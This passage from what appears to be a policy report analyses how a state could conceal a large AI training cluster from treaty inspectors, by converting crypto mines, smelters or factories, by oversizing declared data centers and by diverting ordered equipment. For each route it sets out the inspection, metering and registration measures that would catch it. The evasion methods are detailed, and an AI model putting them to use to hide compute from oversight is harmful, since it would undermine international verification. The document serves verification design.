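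The same record lists a cost of $635 million, which is only $2.4 million per megawatt if it covers all 262 MW. That figure probably leaves out much of the equipment. A later filing that Epoch cites budgets $110 million, or $5.5 million per megawatt, to fit out the interior of one more existing building, which would add about 20 MW. In The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific CEO* (2026), the company's chief executive, Adam Sullivan, puts the full cost of building AI data centers at $11.5–12 million per megawatt, up from about $8 million several years earlier.

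Core Scientific tore out much of its mining infrastructure. In March 2026, the company disclosed that it had to restate its accounts for 2024 and much of 2025 after new auditors arrived, because it had kept mining assets on its books after committing to demolish them. Investors learned about the demolition from this correction. A state-owned miner might not publish one, but its engineers and demolition contractors would still know about the work.

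CoreWeave paid $226.2 million of Core Scientific's $279.2 million capital spending in the last quarter of 2025, so a monitor with access to both companies' accounts would have two chances to notice the project.

Converting a mine reduces the power available for computing because cooling takes a larger share. In one expansion, Core Scientific modified 100 MW of mining infrastructure to get about 70 MW for CoreWeave's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The running example has an IT load of about 100 MW, so it would need a 143 MW mine at that ratio. A 120 MW mine would support about 84,000 H100s.

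Other miners are trying the same thing with mixed results. The chief mining officer of Quebec's Bitfarms, which has since renamed itself Keel Infrastructure, decided in 2023 that the company's power supplies were worth more than its mining (Tully 2026, *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*). The developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a large stake in Genesis Digital Assets to convert its mines (Amir 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*). Hyperscale Data, which is converting a mine in Michigan, has sold all its bitcoin and still needs $74.8 million by March, according to CryptoPotato's *From Bitcoin to AI*. It had $17 million in unrestricted cash at the end of September. A government could cover such a shortfall, so money troubles would do little to stop a covert conversion.

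### xAI's factory in Memphis

In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 GPUs in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The first phase took only 122 days to build, according to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!*

The factory provided a building and large water and gas pipes, but only 8 MW of power was available when the site opened. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that 100,000 GPUs need 155 MW, nearly 30% more than the running example allows. Portable generators made up the shortfall at first. Data Center Dynamics reports that the local utility planned to raise the existing supply to 50 MW for $760,000, and that xAI pledged $24 million for a new 150 MW substation.

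By 2025, the old substation was providing 8 MW and a new one 142 MW, according to *2025 xAI Update* (2025), a fact sheet from the utility MLGW. Nearly 95% of the site's grid power therefore came through newly bought equipment. The larger supply also required an engineering study, upgrades to transmission lines and a vote by the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company.

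A large empty factory can greatly shorten construction without eliminating any power transformer orders. Monitors should rank old industrial sites by the size of their power connection more than by floor area. They should also look for generators, because xAI used them to begin computing well before its substation was ready.

### Microsoft and the Foxconn substation

In 2017, Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, announced a huge display plant in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The plant was to draw six times as much power as the next-largest factory in the state, according to the Journal Sentinel's *Foxconn would get $140 million electricity project* (2017). The grid company finished a substation and new lines in 2020 for nearly $113 million, but Foxconn abandoned the plant. The Information reports that Microsoft moved in when it found one of the country's largest substations unused.

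Microsoft's development needed new electrical equipment as well as a link to the Foxconn substation. The plans included a new 26-acre substation for at least 752 MW, according to WPR's *We Energies plans $100M project to support new Microsoft data center*. The local utility later told regulators that it would spend $335 million on transformers, breakers, relays and other equipment for the development, Urban Milwaukee's *We Energies Will Spend $335 Million on Microsoft Development* reports. The grid company has since proposed two more substations nearby, each on 33.5 acres, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Racine County Western Feed Project*.

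Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) puts the first facility at 369 MW of IT power, with growth to more than 2,200 MW by 2028. A 120 MW cluster might well have fitted within the original substation, so the new orders partly reflect the scale of Microsoft's plans. Even with the existing connection, construction was not especially quick. Microsoft (2026) says the facility took about two years and nearly 10,000 construction workers to build.

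The Wisconsin case also shows that the operator of a data center may not appear in the order book. The utility, We Energies, bought the transformers, so a monitor who searched only for purchases by technology companies would have missed them.

### Which of the 120 MW purchases remain

The next table applies these results to the cluster of 100,000 H100s. It assumes the mine or industrial site has a large enough connection, which for a mine means closer to 143 MW.

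| Item | New site | Mine | Smelter or steelworks | Factory with little power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 3 | 0 | 0–3 | 3 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear line-ups | 3 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 3 |
| Distribution transformers | 48 | 0–48 | Most of 48 | 48 |
| UPS units | About 100 | About 100 | About 100 | About 100 |
| Backup generators | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Coolant distribution units, if liquid cools every rack | About 100 | About 100 | About 100 | About 100 |
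| Air-cooled chillers | About 95 | About 95 | About 95 | About 95 |

Converting a crypto mine avoids new orders for at most 54 of the data center's about 390 large items, but those 54 include the three power transformers. The transformer orders would have given a monitor its best chance of matching equipment to the site.

The ranges for switchgear and distribution transformers reflect uncertainty about how much a conversion can reuse. Sullivan told investors that Core Scientific still buys medium-voltage equipment in advance and can move it between projects. Some of this equipment is for new sites and expansions, so the purchases don't show how much a straightforward conversion would need. Reusing old switchgear avoids a long wait, because Sullivan put the lead time for new switchgear at about 100 weeks, longer than the worst case of 80 weeks in earlier figures. On a treaty timetable like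 New START's, a developer would have to order new switchgear before the talks began.

A covert cluster could also skip the generators and perhaps some of the UPS units, which Sullivan expects some future designs to drop. Cooling is much harder to avoid. Core Scientific bought its site in Dalton, Georgia, as a vacant factory in 2018, and even the site's 28 MW of AI computing relies on air-cooled chillers, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026).

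Chiller orders are weak evidence on their own but far more useful when compared with a list of old crypto mines and smelters. Almost none of those sites has an ordinary reason to receive dozens of chillers, so a monitor could investigate every delivery of that size to a listed site. The yard where the chillers are installed may also be visible in satellite images.

### Whether the load curve gives a conversion away

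A load curve shows how much power a site draws over time. If a utility could tell the curves of mining, smelting and AI training apart, it could notice a conversion without visiting the site. The curves do differ, but most of the differences either happen too fast for an ordinary meter to record or are fairly easy to mask.

Steelmaking is the easiest to recognize. An arc furnace melts scrap in batches that take about an hour, and its power falls nearly to zero between them. A cluster sharing the connection would add a constant 120 MW to that load, which should be obvious. A smelter runs day and night, so its power use is flat and looks much more like a cluster's. It can't shut down for more than a few hours without the metal freezing in its cells.

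Mines also run at full power for long periods, but many switch off when electricity becomes expensive. Cann calls this an essential part of the business. Riot Platforms, a miner in Texas, reported $31.7 million in credits for August 2023, mainly for using less power when the grid was short of it. Switching off can pay because electricity can take up most of a mine's revenue. According to Core Scientific's accounts, its own mining earned $21.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 and used $17.9 million of electricity. If electricity had been 20% more expensive, it would have cost about as much as the mining earned.

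With expensive chips, shutting down when electricity prices rise rarely saves money. If the cluster's chips cost $3 billion and last four years, each idle hour wastes about $86,000. The site uses 120 megawatt-hours an hour, so electricity would have to cost over $700 per megawatt-hour, many times the normal wholesale price, before stopping saved money. A mine that used to cut its power use when prices rose and suddenly stops doing so is therefore worth inspecting.

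However, the test can wrongly flag a real mine or miss an AI site. A mine with a fixed-price contract may never have followed electricity prices, and AI sites can cut their load when asked. xAI's agreement in Memphis requires it to reduce consumption when demand is high, and The Information reports tests in which software cut an AI site's power use by 20% or more while heavy work continued. A covert cluster that paused for 5% of the year would lose only about 5% of its computing, so inspectors shouldn't clear a mine just because its load curve still has gaps.

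Training does produce a distinctive power pattern over seconds, because thousands of chips often stop together to exchange results or save a copy of the model, then restart together. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 could swing a data center's power draw by tens of megawatts almost instantly. But utilities usually bill large customers on averages over 15 minutes or longer. If the load fell by 50 MW for 30 seconds, a 15-minute average would drop by less than 2 MW. A monitor would need a fast recorder at the substation, and large batteries behind the meter could smooth the swings before they reached the recorder. xAI's site has 150 MW of such batteries for backup and reliability.

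Fast recorders should still distinguish a smelter from computers, because a smelter's rectifiers distort the current in a recognizable way. Crypto mines would be harder to distinguish from AI data centers, because their machines use the same general kind of power supply as AI servers.

Comparing a site's electricity use with its output is more promising. A smelter that diverts 120 MW to computers makes about 75,000 fewer tonnes of aluminium a year and needs about 145,000 fewer tonnes of alumina, the powder it smelts, so inspectors could compare its power bill with its shipments. Electricity use per tonne varies by about 7% either way. At a smelter producing 300,000 tonnes a year, that is around 34 MW, so a 120 MW diversion should be noticeable. At a smelter producing a million tonnes, normal variation could hide nearly all of the diversion unless inspectors knew that plant's own efficiency.

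Inspectors can check mines in a similar way, by comparing earnings with power use. If an average machine uses 20 joules per trillion guesses, a 120 MW mine contributes about 0.6% of the world's bitcoin mining and should earn nearly three bitcoins a day. Payment records can show whether it does, but not where the machines are. An owner could present earnings from another mine, so inspectors would still need to see the machines running.

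### Registers, notices and visits

The most direct response is a register of every large grid connection. Each entry would list the owner, location, contracted power, substation equipment and current use. A threshold of 50 MW would be low enough to cover the running example, but it would miss a smaller cluster or one spread over several sites. Utilities already have nearly all of this information because they need it to operate the grid.

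The register should list unused connections too. A register of only the connections in use would have missed the Foxconn substation, which had plenty of capacity and no customer. The register also needs to cover large gas supplies. Sullivan says cloud companies now accept on-site generation for more than half of a site's power, and that Core Scientific can install hundreds of megawatts of it within 18 months.

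A state might leave a site off the register or report a false use for it. Omitting a site with a 120 MW connection is risky because high-voltage lines and substations are hard to hide and grid engineers know where they are. A false use is harder to detect, and the utility may answer to the same government. Inspectors can therefore use the register to decide where to go, but they still have to visit the sites.

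Parties could also be required to give notice before changing how a large connection is used. Existing rules produce such notice only incidentally. The Texas record for Denton describes the work as converting "bitcoin mining buildings into data centers", but it belongs to a programme that checks access for people with disabilities, and its registration date is two weeks after the listed start of work. In Wisconsin, a law passed for Foxconn exempted the utility from seeking approval for Microsoft's equipment, although the utility still sent regulators a notice.

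Power regulators mainly care about changes in load. xAI's request attracted a formal study because it sought far more power than the site already had. A crypto mine converted to an AI data center within its existing power limit gives the utility much less reason to ask questions. An agreement would have to require operators to report the change of use, and make any unreported conversion a violation even if no AI chips have arrived. Inspectors could then act when they found chillers and fibre, without proving that the equipment was meant for AI.

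Inspectors need to visit often enough to find a conversion while it is under way, because a finished cluster could break the draft agreement's training limit within hours. At Denton they would have had seven months before the first 8 MW started up, but xAI took only 122 days, or about four months. A visit every three months would fall within even that shorter period. Inspectors should give priority to former mines, mines that have changed owners, and industrial sites that have recently closed.

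### How many sites there are

The number of large mines limits how many sites an evader could convert. In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power* cites an estimate of 941 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, with 35.6% in the United States. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, mining would draw about 19 GW worldwide and 6.7 GW in the United States. Even if every mine were exactly 143 MW, there would be about 130 in the world and 47 in the United States. Visiting all 47 U.S. sites four times a year would take fewer than 200 visits.

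These numbers are rough because the estimate infers where mining takes place and machines vary a lot in efficiency. Miners who went into hiding after China's 2021 ban may also be missing from public lists. The trend still gives inspectors a starting point. American mining fell from about 389 to 335 exahashes per second in a year, a drop equivalent to roughly 1.1 GW if efficiency stayed the same. Some of those machines may have moved or shut down, and some of the sites are now AI data centers, so an inspector would want to find out what happened at each site.

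Commercial demand is also using up the best sites. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that only crypto miners could offer both power and size. When a company openly converts a mine, it becomes a declared data center, which leaves one fewer site for a covert buyer.

Smelters are a bigger problem for monitoring that relies on national electricity totals, but not for checks of individual sites. China makes about 44 million tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes around 70 GW, so the hidden cluster would use less than 0.2% of the industry's electricity, too little to show up in a national total. But aluminium smelters number only in the low hundreds worldwide, and trade analysts can name most of them. Steelworks and chemical plants add many more sites, and new ones keep appearing. For example, The Information describes developers taking over land and grid connections prepared for hydrogen plants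 that were never built.

An existing data center may be the easiest building to convert. Meta replaced ordinary servers with GPUs in five of its older data centers in Ohio within months, according to The Information. Such a site already has chillers, backup power and fibre as well as transformers, so it needs few of the purchases that would reveal a converted mine. Since the draft agreement's register covers only AI chips, a register of large power connections would have to include these buildings too, and inspectors would have to check what is in the racks.

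## Building declared data centers larger than their stated use needs

A state that can build openly can declare a new data center instead of repurposing an old smelter or mine. It can order more transformers, switchgear and chillers than the declared computers require, and use the surplus to run undeclared AI chips on the same site or next door. Every order is lawful, the buyer and address match a declared project, and an inspector who checks a particular transformer will find it at its recorded location.

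Order matching can expose three transformers out of 250 if they can't be matched to a site. If the same three are ordered for a declared campus, the monitor has to work out how many transformers the campus really needs. That is much harder to judge from order records, so procurement monitoring is weakest against this form of evasion.

### Nameplate capacity and redundancy

A data center's nameplate capacity is the total of the ratings on its equipment. It is usually well above what the site ever draws, mainly because of redundant equipment that keeps the site running when something fails. Designers call one spare unit "N+1" and a complete duplicate set "2N".

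Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power its computers use. The running example of 100,000 H100s draws 120 MW in total for 100 MW of computers, so its PUE is 1.2. A declared campus with a 400 MW grid connection and the same PUE could run 333 MW of computers, and the hidden cluster would use 30% of that capacity.

Suppose the campus uses 80 MVA power transformers. Five can carry 400 MW, so an N+1 design has six. If the designer splits the campus into two halves with separate substations, each half needs three transformers plus a spare, for a total of eight. Both designs are reasonable, but the second has 160 MVA more capacity, which is more than the hidden cluster needs. A monitor who sees an order for eight can't tell whether the last two are there for reliability.

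A spare transformer doesn't supply extra electricity, though. If the declared computers already used the full 400 MW, a hidden cluster would push the total to 520 MW, and the utility would notice. The evader therefore needs declared computers that draw less than the campus's connection can supply.

### How much of the 400 MW normally goes unused

Some published figures come from a practice called power oversubscription. Operators connect more servers than the power supply could support if all of them ran at full power, because that rarely happens. Software slows some of the work when total power use gets close to the limit.

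*A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) cites results from Google and Microsoft. A Google system produced a 9–25% gain in oversubscription by slowing work that wasn't urgent. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, raised its safe level of oversubscription from about 6% to about 12% by learning which customers' virtual machines could tolerate being slowed.

These percentages roughly indicate the ordinary margin. If a site with a 400 MW supply could run 25% more servers on it, its existing servers must peak at around 320 MW, which leaves 80 MW. The table shows the same calculation for the other percentages.

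| Extra servers the supply could carry | Peak draw of existing servers | Unused | Campuses needed to hide 120 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Azure, earlier) | 377 MW | 23 MW | 6 |
| 9% (Google, low) | 367 MW | 33 MW | 4 |
| 12% (Azure, later) | 357 MW | 43 MW | 3 |
| 25% (Google, high) | 320 MW | 80 MW | 2 |

Two to six ordinary campuses could therefore hold the hidden cluster without exceeding a normal margin. A country adding 10 GW of data centers a year builds the equivalent of 25 such campuses, which would have room for 4 to 16 hidden clusters. Putting the whole cluster on one campus would be riskier, because the declared computers would have to leave 120 MW free, 50% more than the highest figure in the table.

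These are estimates of what two companies could recover with good software, mostly from ordinary computing, so they are only a guide to AI sites. An operator that already oversubscribes has less left to recover.

Excess capacity is harder to hide at a data center declared for AI training than at one declared for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. According to *Lit Silicon* (2025), training uses nearly all the power provided for it, while inference leaves much more unused. This is a problem for the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit large training runs and leave many declared sites doing mainly inference.

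*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes how Meta planned a 150 MW site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and each hall has three main switchboards, for a total of 60 switchboards rated at about 3 MW each. Meta used to plan on 2.5 MW of computers per switchboard, but for this site it allowed 2.7 MW and left 0.3 MW for cooling. Changing this planning assumption made room for another 12 MW of computers, or about 12,000 H100s at 1 kW each, without adding switchboards.

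Meta also limits the power of each chip. A GB200 can draw 1,200 watts, but Meta calculated that it would get the most computing from a fixed power supply by installing more chips and running each at 80% of that, or 960 watts. Each chip loses little performance because many operations don't need full power. Memory speed, for instance, stays the same down to 1,000 watts and is 15% lower at 800 watts.

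A monitor who assumed that all 83,000 chips drew their full 1,200 watts would overestimate the site's needs by 20 MW. On the 400 MW campus, the same mistake would add about 44 MW of computers, or 53 MW with cooling, and the excess from three such campuses would be enough to power the hidden cluster. Meta's planning formula also multiplies by 0.90, because all the components are unlikely to peak at once, and this 10% adjustment represents another 33 MW of computers on the 400 MW campus. A monitor working only from orders has to guess all these figures, and reasonable guesses differ by tens of megawatts.

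### Where the undeclared chips could be

Undeclared chips could sit in the declared halls, in an extra hall that the operator describes as ordinary cloud computing, or in a neighboring building that draws its power from the campus.

| Location | What the orders show | What remains visible on site |
|---|---|---|
| Declared halls | Little or nothing beyond the normal margin | Unregistered chips in the racks, higher power use |
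| Extra "cloud" hall | A larger but openly declared project | AI servers, dense racks, heavy fibre cabling |
| Neighboring building | More switchgear and cable than the campus needs | A cable trench, outgoing breakers, cooling equipment with no matching grid connection |

In declared halls, the evader fills racks that the power supply can already support. Inspectors couldn't easily spot these racks by walking past, because AI halls contain a mixture of equipment, which Ardestani and colleagues list as racks of GPUs, ordinary servers, storage, network switches and cooling units. But inspectors wouldn't have to open many racks. Suppose a campus has 15,000 racks, and 3,125 of them contain the hidden 100,000 H100s, at 32 chips per rack. Opening 13 racks at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one with hidden chips. If the evader divides the cluster among six campuses of that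 size, inspectors need to open about 85 racks at a campus for the same chance.

An operator could plausibly pass off an extra AI hall as cloud capacity, since most data center electricity goes to work other than AI. High rack power, liquid cooling and large amounts of fibre suggest AI use, but air-cooled H100s can fit into a fairly ordinary hall. Measuring how power use varies wouldn't settle the matter either. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even detailed power data from inside a data center can't yet reliably identify the work being done, whether or not the operator tries to disguise it.

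Inspectors can avoid that problem by checking the hardware. If an operator declares that a hall contains no AI chips, finding one AI server there shows the declaration is false, whatever the server was computing. Operators could run other heavy computing on chips that aren't specialized for AI, an option listed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

Supplying a neighboring building requires a feeder, a cable circuit from the campus switchgear. At 13,800 volts, 120 MW requires about 5,000 amperes. One buried circuit typically carries around 500, so the builder would need about ten circuits in a trench several metres wide. At 138,000 volts, a single circuit could be enough, but the neighboring building would need its own power transformers. Either way, the building would need cooling for 120 MW at an address where the utility has no large customer.

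### Why a known site is easier to check

In all three cases, the monitor already knows which site to inspect. On a single campus, all the grid power enters at a few points, and inspectors can follow every cable from the substation.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring known sites remains feasible even if dangerous AI comes to need far fewer chips, because inspectors can monitor each chip individually. As a last resort, someone can cut the power to the whole facility from one place. Hidden sites, however, get much harder to find as they shrink. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors.

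Their argument assumes that the inspectors know about every chip on the site. A secret hall inside a monitored facility breaks that assumption. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats clusters hidden inside known data centers as a separate problem from standalone hidden clusters. Inspectors need a way to confirm that they have seen the entire building.

### Checking the building against its drawings

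Nuclear inspectors check facilities against their declared designs through a procedure called design information verification. A state first fills in a questionnaire about a planned facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, and about where nuclear material will be stored and moved. The IAEA examines the answers, then its inspectors visit during construction to compare the building with the drawings. The state must report later changes.

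Inspectors have to visit early because some parts of a nuclear plant later become impossible to inspect. As *IAEA Design Information Verification Authorities for Small Modular Reactors* explains, inspectors check components before builders join them and close off access. At Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was built to separate plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA used laser scanners to record pipework in rooms that would later be too radioactive to enter.

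*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes similar checks for data centers, to make sure that they have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. It gives the idea only a few lines and ranks it as a supplementary measure. The checks deserve more attention for oversized campuses, because counting chips in known halls is of little use if inspectors don't know about other halls.

The most useful document for inspectors would be the single-line diagram, an electrical drawing that shows every transformer, breaker and feeder on a site. They could start at the substation and confirm that each outgoing breaker supplies a load on the drawing. At Meta's figure of 2.7 MW per main switchboard, the 400 MW campus would have about 124 switchboards. A hidden 100 MW of computers would need about 37, which would be very hard to overlook.

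Inspectors should estimate a site's capacity by adding up the ratings of its switchboards, and use the smaller panels that the switchboards feed to find out where the power goes. At Meta's site, these panels are rated at up to 197.5 kW. The panels below a switchboard can have a higher combined rating than the switchboard because Meta doesn't expect to load them all fully, so adding up the panel ratings would overstate the site's capacity.

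Visits would be most useful before workers fill in the cable trenches and before the switchgear is live, when it's still safe to open every cabinet. On a later visit, inspectors should compare the finished halls with the floor plan and external dimensions. At existing campuses, they would have to rely on the builder's final drawings and on instruments that trace buried cables, so they couldn't be as sure they had found everything.

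Factory-built equipment complicates inspection of both nuclear reactors and data centers. Makers of small reactors plan to assemble major components in factories, but the IAEA's authority to verify designs applies at "facilities", which may not include those factories. Data center builders buy complete power rooms that arrive as closed modules. An agreement could let inspectors visit the factory or open a random sample of modules on delivery.

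The timing of the declaration matters too. States originally had to give the IAEA design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. After 1992 the agency asked for it as soon as a state decided to build. Iran accepted that rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it would go back to the old one. In September 2009 it told the agency about an enrichment plant under construction inside a mountain at Fordow. The agency didn't accept that Iran could drop the rule on its own, but it had lost the chance to watch the plant being built.

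If a register covered only chips, developers would have nothing to register until a campus's first servers arrived, which is also the weakness of the 180-day rule. An agreement should instead require developers to submit drawings when they commit to a project, perhaps for every data center above 50 MW.

Developers can make inspection easier by planning for it. The nuclear industry calls this safeguards by design, and Whitlock (2024) describes it as most effective when it begins before construction. In a data center, developers could leave space for the monitor's meters and give cameras a clear view of the loading doors. Safeguards by design is voluntary in the nuclear industry, and Whitlock emphasizes that it doesn't replace a state's duty to provide design information early.

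### Metering the campus

Drawings show where power can go, and meters show how much actually goes there. Inspectors could put their own meter at the substation and calculate:

*unexplained power = grid supply + on-site generation − declared computers − cooling and losses*

This resembles the national balance, but it covers a far smaller total. A 3% error is 300 MW for a country adding 10 GW of data centers, but only 12 MW for a 400 MW campus. If the inspectors again accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should investigate when about 20 MW or more is unexplained. A hidden load of 120 MW would exceed that threshold almost every time.

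Splitting the cluster among six campuses would put 20 MW on each. Each campus would then have about an even chance of setting off the alarm, and if the errors were independent, the chance that at least one did would be 99%. With a 5% error, that chance falls to 84%. Six honest campuses would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time, but inspectors are already on site and can resolve it by looking in more racks.

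These results depend on the operator accurately reporting how much power its declared computers use. An operator could claim that its chips were drawing 1,200 watts each while running them at 960, and use the other 240 watts per chip to power hidden chips. Inspectors therefore need to measure the power used by the declared computers as well as the power entering the site.

Monitors shouldn't rely on readings from the servers' own power supplies, which Ardestani and colleagues found to be consistently too high. That error is safe for an operator trying to avoid an overload, but it would lead a monitor to attribute electricity used by undeclared chips to the declared servers. Meta instead uses sensors in the panels, which measure several racks together and are more accurate.

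The 400 MW campus would need about 1,700 meters to cover every panel. Metering each server would be more precise but would take about 33,000 meters with 10 kW servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the same tradeoff. A few ordinary meters could measure a whole site, but their readings would include cooling and other equipment whose power inspectors would have to estimate.

Inspectors can also compare the electricity with the work that the operator says its chips have done:

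*chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)*

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. At 50% utilization, a declared workload of 10²⁴ operations takes about 278,000 H100-hours. If the meters show 400,000 active chip-hours, the site may have done undeclared work, or its chips may have averaged only 35% utilization. Both are plausible, since utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%. Comparing declared work with metered chip-hours is too imprecise to find a small violation, but it makes large exaggerations harder to sustain.

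A substation meter would miss electricity that came from another source, such as a hidden cable or an unmetered generator. Diesel generators supplying 120 MW would burn roughly a tanker truck of fuel every hour, which would be easy to see. Gas turbines on a pipeline would be less obvious, so the monitor should meter the gas supply too.

### Comparing electricity with heat

Inspectors can use the cooling system to check the meters, because the heat it removes should match the electricity the computers use. Where water carries the heat away, they need its flow and its temperature on the way in and out:

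*heat in megawatts = 4.19 × flow in tonnes per second × temperature rise in °C*

If the cooling water warms by 10°C, 333 MW of computers need about 8 tonnes of it a second. Another 100 MW would add about 2.4 tonnes a second.

If the water removes more heat than the metered electricity could produce, the building probably has an unmetered supply. If it removes much less, some of the electricity may be leaving the campus, for example through a feeder to a neighboring building. That power would pass through the campus substation but release its heat next door.

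The method works less well at air-cooled sites. Meta's 150 MW site has no central liquid cooling, so its heat leaves in the air, and airflow through a large building is hard to measure accurately. The weather also affects how much electricity the cooling uses. At the Meta site, cooling briefly used more power in summer than planners had allowed for, so inspectors would need to compare readings over whole seasons before treating a small discrepancy as suspicious.

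### Honest reasons for a surplus

If inspectors treated every surplus as a violation, they would accuse most of the industry, because operators often have good reasons to have more capacity than they need. They install spares, build campuses in stages and ask for a large grid connection early because the next one could take years. Forecasts also go wrong. Meta, for example, has to plan its power supply 6 to 12 months before a new generation of chips goes on sale, using limited data from the manufacturer.

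The agreement itself could make surpluses much more common. Campuses designed for rapid AI growth would lose much of their expected work if large training runs became illegal, and some might stand half empty for years.

Inspectors don't have to decide whether a forecast was reasonable, however, because a bad forecast can explain an empty hall but not undeclared chips inside it. An agreement could therefore allow unused capacity as long as inspectors could lock the breakers that supply it and attach tamper-evident seals. The operator would give notice when it needed the hall. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft by Scher and colleagues already has a similar rule requiring operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

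A large surplus can still help inspectors decide where to look first. Ardestani and colleagues say that power is now scarcer than AI chips and that leaving it unused costs more than the electricity is worth. A commercial AI company with 120 MW to spare would normally try to use it. If the power sits unused for several years, inspectors should ask why, although a state-owned operator may care less about the money.

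The workload is a more serious objection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. Cameras and meters can cover the time between visits. Scher and colleagues go further and would require continuous verification at declared clusters, noting that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present. If covering a campus around the clock took ten people, the 25 campuses built in one year would need 250.

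### Halls that inspectors can't enter

Some halls will hold military or intelligence computers, and companies will want to protect their designs from competitors. The openness that would prove compliance may also make a state less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. An evader could exploit this tradeoff by declaring the extra hall secret.

Commercial secrets are easier to protect, since inspectors only need to identify and count hardware, not to see the software or copy any data. Company staff can accompany them, and the monitor's devices can store readings for inspectors to check on site instead of sending them over the internet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that owners could also take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they contain nothing else.

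Inspectors may have to stay outside military halls. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, is a precedent for this kind of inspection. Harack and colleagues credit the treaty's success partly to equipment that let the United States check missiles as they left a Soviet factory. American inspectors worked at the factory gate and didn't have to see the production line.

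The equivalent for a closed hall would be a meter on every cable going in and a camera at every door. These would limit how many AI chips the hall could contain, but couldn't show whether it contained any. A simpler approach is to keep secret computing off large AI campuses, and Harack and colleagues recommend separating AI infrastructure from sensitive sites where possible.

If a closed hall has to stay, the agreement could cap its power supply. A hall with a 5 MW feeder could run at most about 4,200 H100s. That is far above the draft's limit of 16, and 24 such halls could power the whole 100,000-chip cluster, so negotiators would also have to limit how many closed halls each party could keep.

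## Moving ordered units from declared projects to hidden ones

A state can also divert equipment after delivery, moving it from its declared use to an undeclared one. For example, a hospital, factory, utility or declared data center might openly buy a transformer and receive it at the address on the order, and a truck might later take it to a hidden cluster. Surplus equipment at an oversized campus, by contrast, stays where inspectors can trace the cables.

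The order and delivery records are accurate, so matching them to the declared site won't reveal the diversion. A monitor can still discover that the unit is missing by checking the site after the move, and may notice the move itself if the unit is large.

### Spares, abandoned projects and resellers

Spares are the easiest units to take because no work stops when they leave. The 120 MW project in the running example orders three power transformers but needs only two to operate. Its maintenance inventory should list the third, so a monitor can compare the number delivered with the number installed or in the yard. The owner might claim that a missing spare is away for repair, but the repair shop can confirm or deny that.

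A cancelled project can supply, all at once, nearly everything a hidden cluster needs. The deliveries then conflict with the construction records, since a site that has received transformers should also have foundations for them and a grid connection under way. Most phantom data centers never buy equipment, so a project that has paid for transformers but poured no concrete is worth a visit, although some of these projects will have stalled because the owner ran out of money.

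Resale through an intermediary hides the user's name from the manufacturer, but the order may not fit the intermediary's own finances and premises. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes Hao Global, a Texas company that prosecutors say had almost no assets and received more than $50 million in transfers linked to China. A transformer maker that asked such a customer for its grid-connection agreement would probably find that the customer had none.

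### Taking 5% from each project

Suppose the hidden cluster gets all its equipment from declared data centers, and each gives up 5% of its units. The number of projects needed is:

*projects = 120 ÷ (0.05 × size of each project in MW)*

That comes to 20 projects of 120 MW each, or six campuses of 400 MW. Either way, the total is 2,400 MW, almost a quarter of what a country adding 10 GW a year would build in a year.

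The table shows what each of those 20 projects would lose on average and how long a replacement would take at the lead times given earlier.

| Item | Ordered by each project | Average loss at 5% | Wait for a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | 95 | 4.75 | 26–40 weeks |
| Distribution transformer | 48 | 2.4 | 40–50 weeks |
| Medium-voltage switchgear line-up | 3 | 0.15 | Low 30s to 80 weeks, or more |
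| Power transformer | 3 | 0.15 | Over 52 weeks; 128 on average in mid-2025 |

A power transformer can't be divided, so diverting 15% would mean taking a whole one from each of three of the 20 projects. Projects that lose a spare can still open on time, but they have no backup if a transformer fails. A project without a spare would lose half its supply and might wait more than two years to get it back. Small sites have the same problem with smaller equipment. A hospital with four distribution transformers would lose a quarter of them if one were diverted, and its engineers would be very unlikely to miss that.

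A 120 MW data center that is two or three distribution transformers short can open at about 95% of its capacity and wait up to 50 weeks for the rest. If it runs H100s, about 5,000 chips worth $150 million could sit idle for nearly a quarter of a four-year life. That would waste around $36 million per project, or $720 million across all 20, which is more than the estimated cost of stockpiling the equipment for the hidden cluster. The operator could avoid most of this loss by running all its chips at slightly lower power, as Meta does.

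The project could also order 50 or 51 distribution transformers instead of 48, without any delay. A monitor couldn't object to two or three spares at one project. Replacement orders are easier to question, because the project has to explain why it needs more units than its drawings show after all the original ones have arrived.

### The Siemens turbines at Taman

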